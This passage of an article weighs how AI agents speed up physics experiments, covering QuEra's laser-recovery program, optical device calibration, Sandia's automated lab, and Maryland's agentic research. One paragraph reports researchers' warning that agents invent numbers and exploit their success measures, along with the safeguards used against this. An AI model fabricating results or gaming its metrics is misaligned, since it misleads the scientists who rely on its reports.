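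The article gives no number of runs and mentions no outside check. Even if the claim is accurate, it implies only a modest gain in speed while working. If a week's work is 40 hours and the night lasts 12, Claude works 3.3 times as fast as a person, and the rest of the gain comes from working while people sleep. An excited rubidium atom typically emits light within tens of billionths of a second, so almost all the delay in this experiment came from people, and an AI can remove that kind of delay without being a better reasoner.

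QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, had a similar delay. Its machines stop when a laser drifts off its exact frequency, and QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports that an expert sometimes had to drive to the laboratory at night to fix this. The company let Claude experiment on a test laser with deliberately introduced faults, then turned what Claude found into an ordinary control program. iXBT reports that the program restored the laser in 695 of 700 trials, usually in under six seconds, compared with five to ten minutes for a specialist. An earlier recovery script had taken four specialists three weeks to write and could handle only faults they had foreseen. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*, QuEra's engineers set the boundaries, supervised the work and decided what counted as success. The trials took place on a test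 bench, so they don't show how the program handles faults that nobody thought to introduce.

The clearest sign that more can be learned from fewer tests comes from a different optical experiment. *In Situ Training of Optical Neural Networks by Coding Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that program devices which calculate with light. From 48 measurements, the agents worked out one device's magnifications, distortions and sensitivity to tilt. Their values agreed with those of a conventional computer model that had needed tens of thousands of calibration images, at least two hundred times as many.

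The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the conventional model had to learn the device's behaviour in detail, while the agents estimated a limited set of properties. The agents also started with knowledge of lenses and mirrors from textbooks and manuals. This is another example of the advantage of a good prior, which shrinks where textbooks contain little relevant information.

A team at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States had discovered how to steer the light from an LED and, according to Sandia Lab News, expected to spend years refining the technique. Optics & Photonics News' *Self-driving lab finds strategy for light control* reports that an automated laboratory at Sandia concentrated the light up to four times more strongly in the chosen direction. Prasad Iyer, one of the physicists, said he would not have tried the laboratory's method because it went against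 the current understanding of how such light behaves. An automated laboratory like this one can save time by testing an idea that people would have ruled out.

### Checking the results

As experiments and analysis get faster, checking results takes up more of the total time. Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, describe six projects in which AI agents worked with physicists at the University of Maryland. In one, an agent set up an uncalibrated spectrometer and brought it to a precision of about one hertz. In another, an agent found a sequence of control pulses that performed more than ten times better than published ones, though only in simulation. Reed and colleagues warn that such agents invent numbers and exploit whatever measure of success they are given. They therefore fix the scoring program before the work starts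 and have separate agents check each result without seeing the first agent's reasoning. They leave precise measurement of the system's performance to future work.

Some newer projects leave people even less to do. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), one model acts as principal investigator, another runs the instruments and a third manages the work. People assembled the apparatus, described what it could do and set limits on voltage and power. *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform* (2026) claims the first discovery of a previously unreported physical mechanism by an AI working alone. The claim comes from the team that built the system, and other physicists will need to repeat the measurements before it is well supported.

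Sky News Arabia describes a researcher who asked ChatGPT and Claude to choose a topic in high-energy physics and write a paper on it together. The models produced a draft within hours, and people then spent weeks checking the calculations. If the draft took six hours and the checking three weeks, an instant draft would have saved about 1% of the total time. A model that made fewer mistakes would need less checking, but the researcher would first have to check its work to find out that it made fewer.
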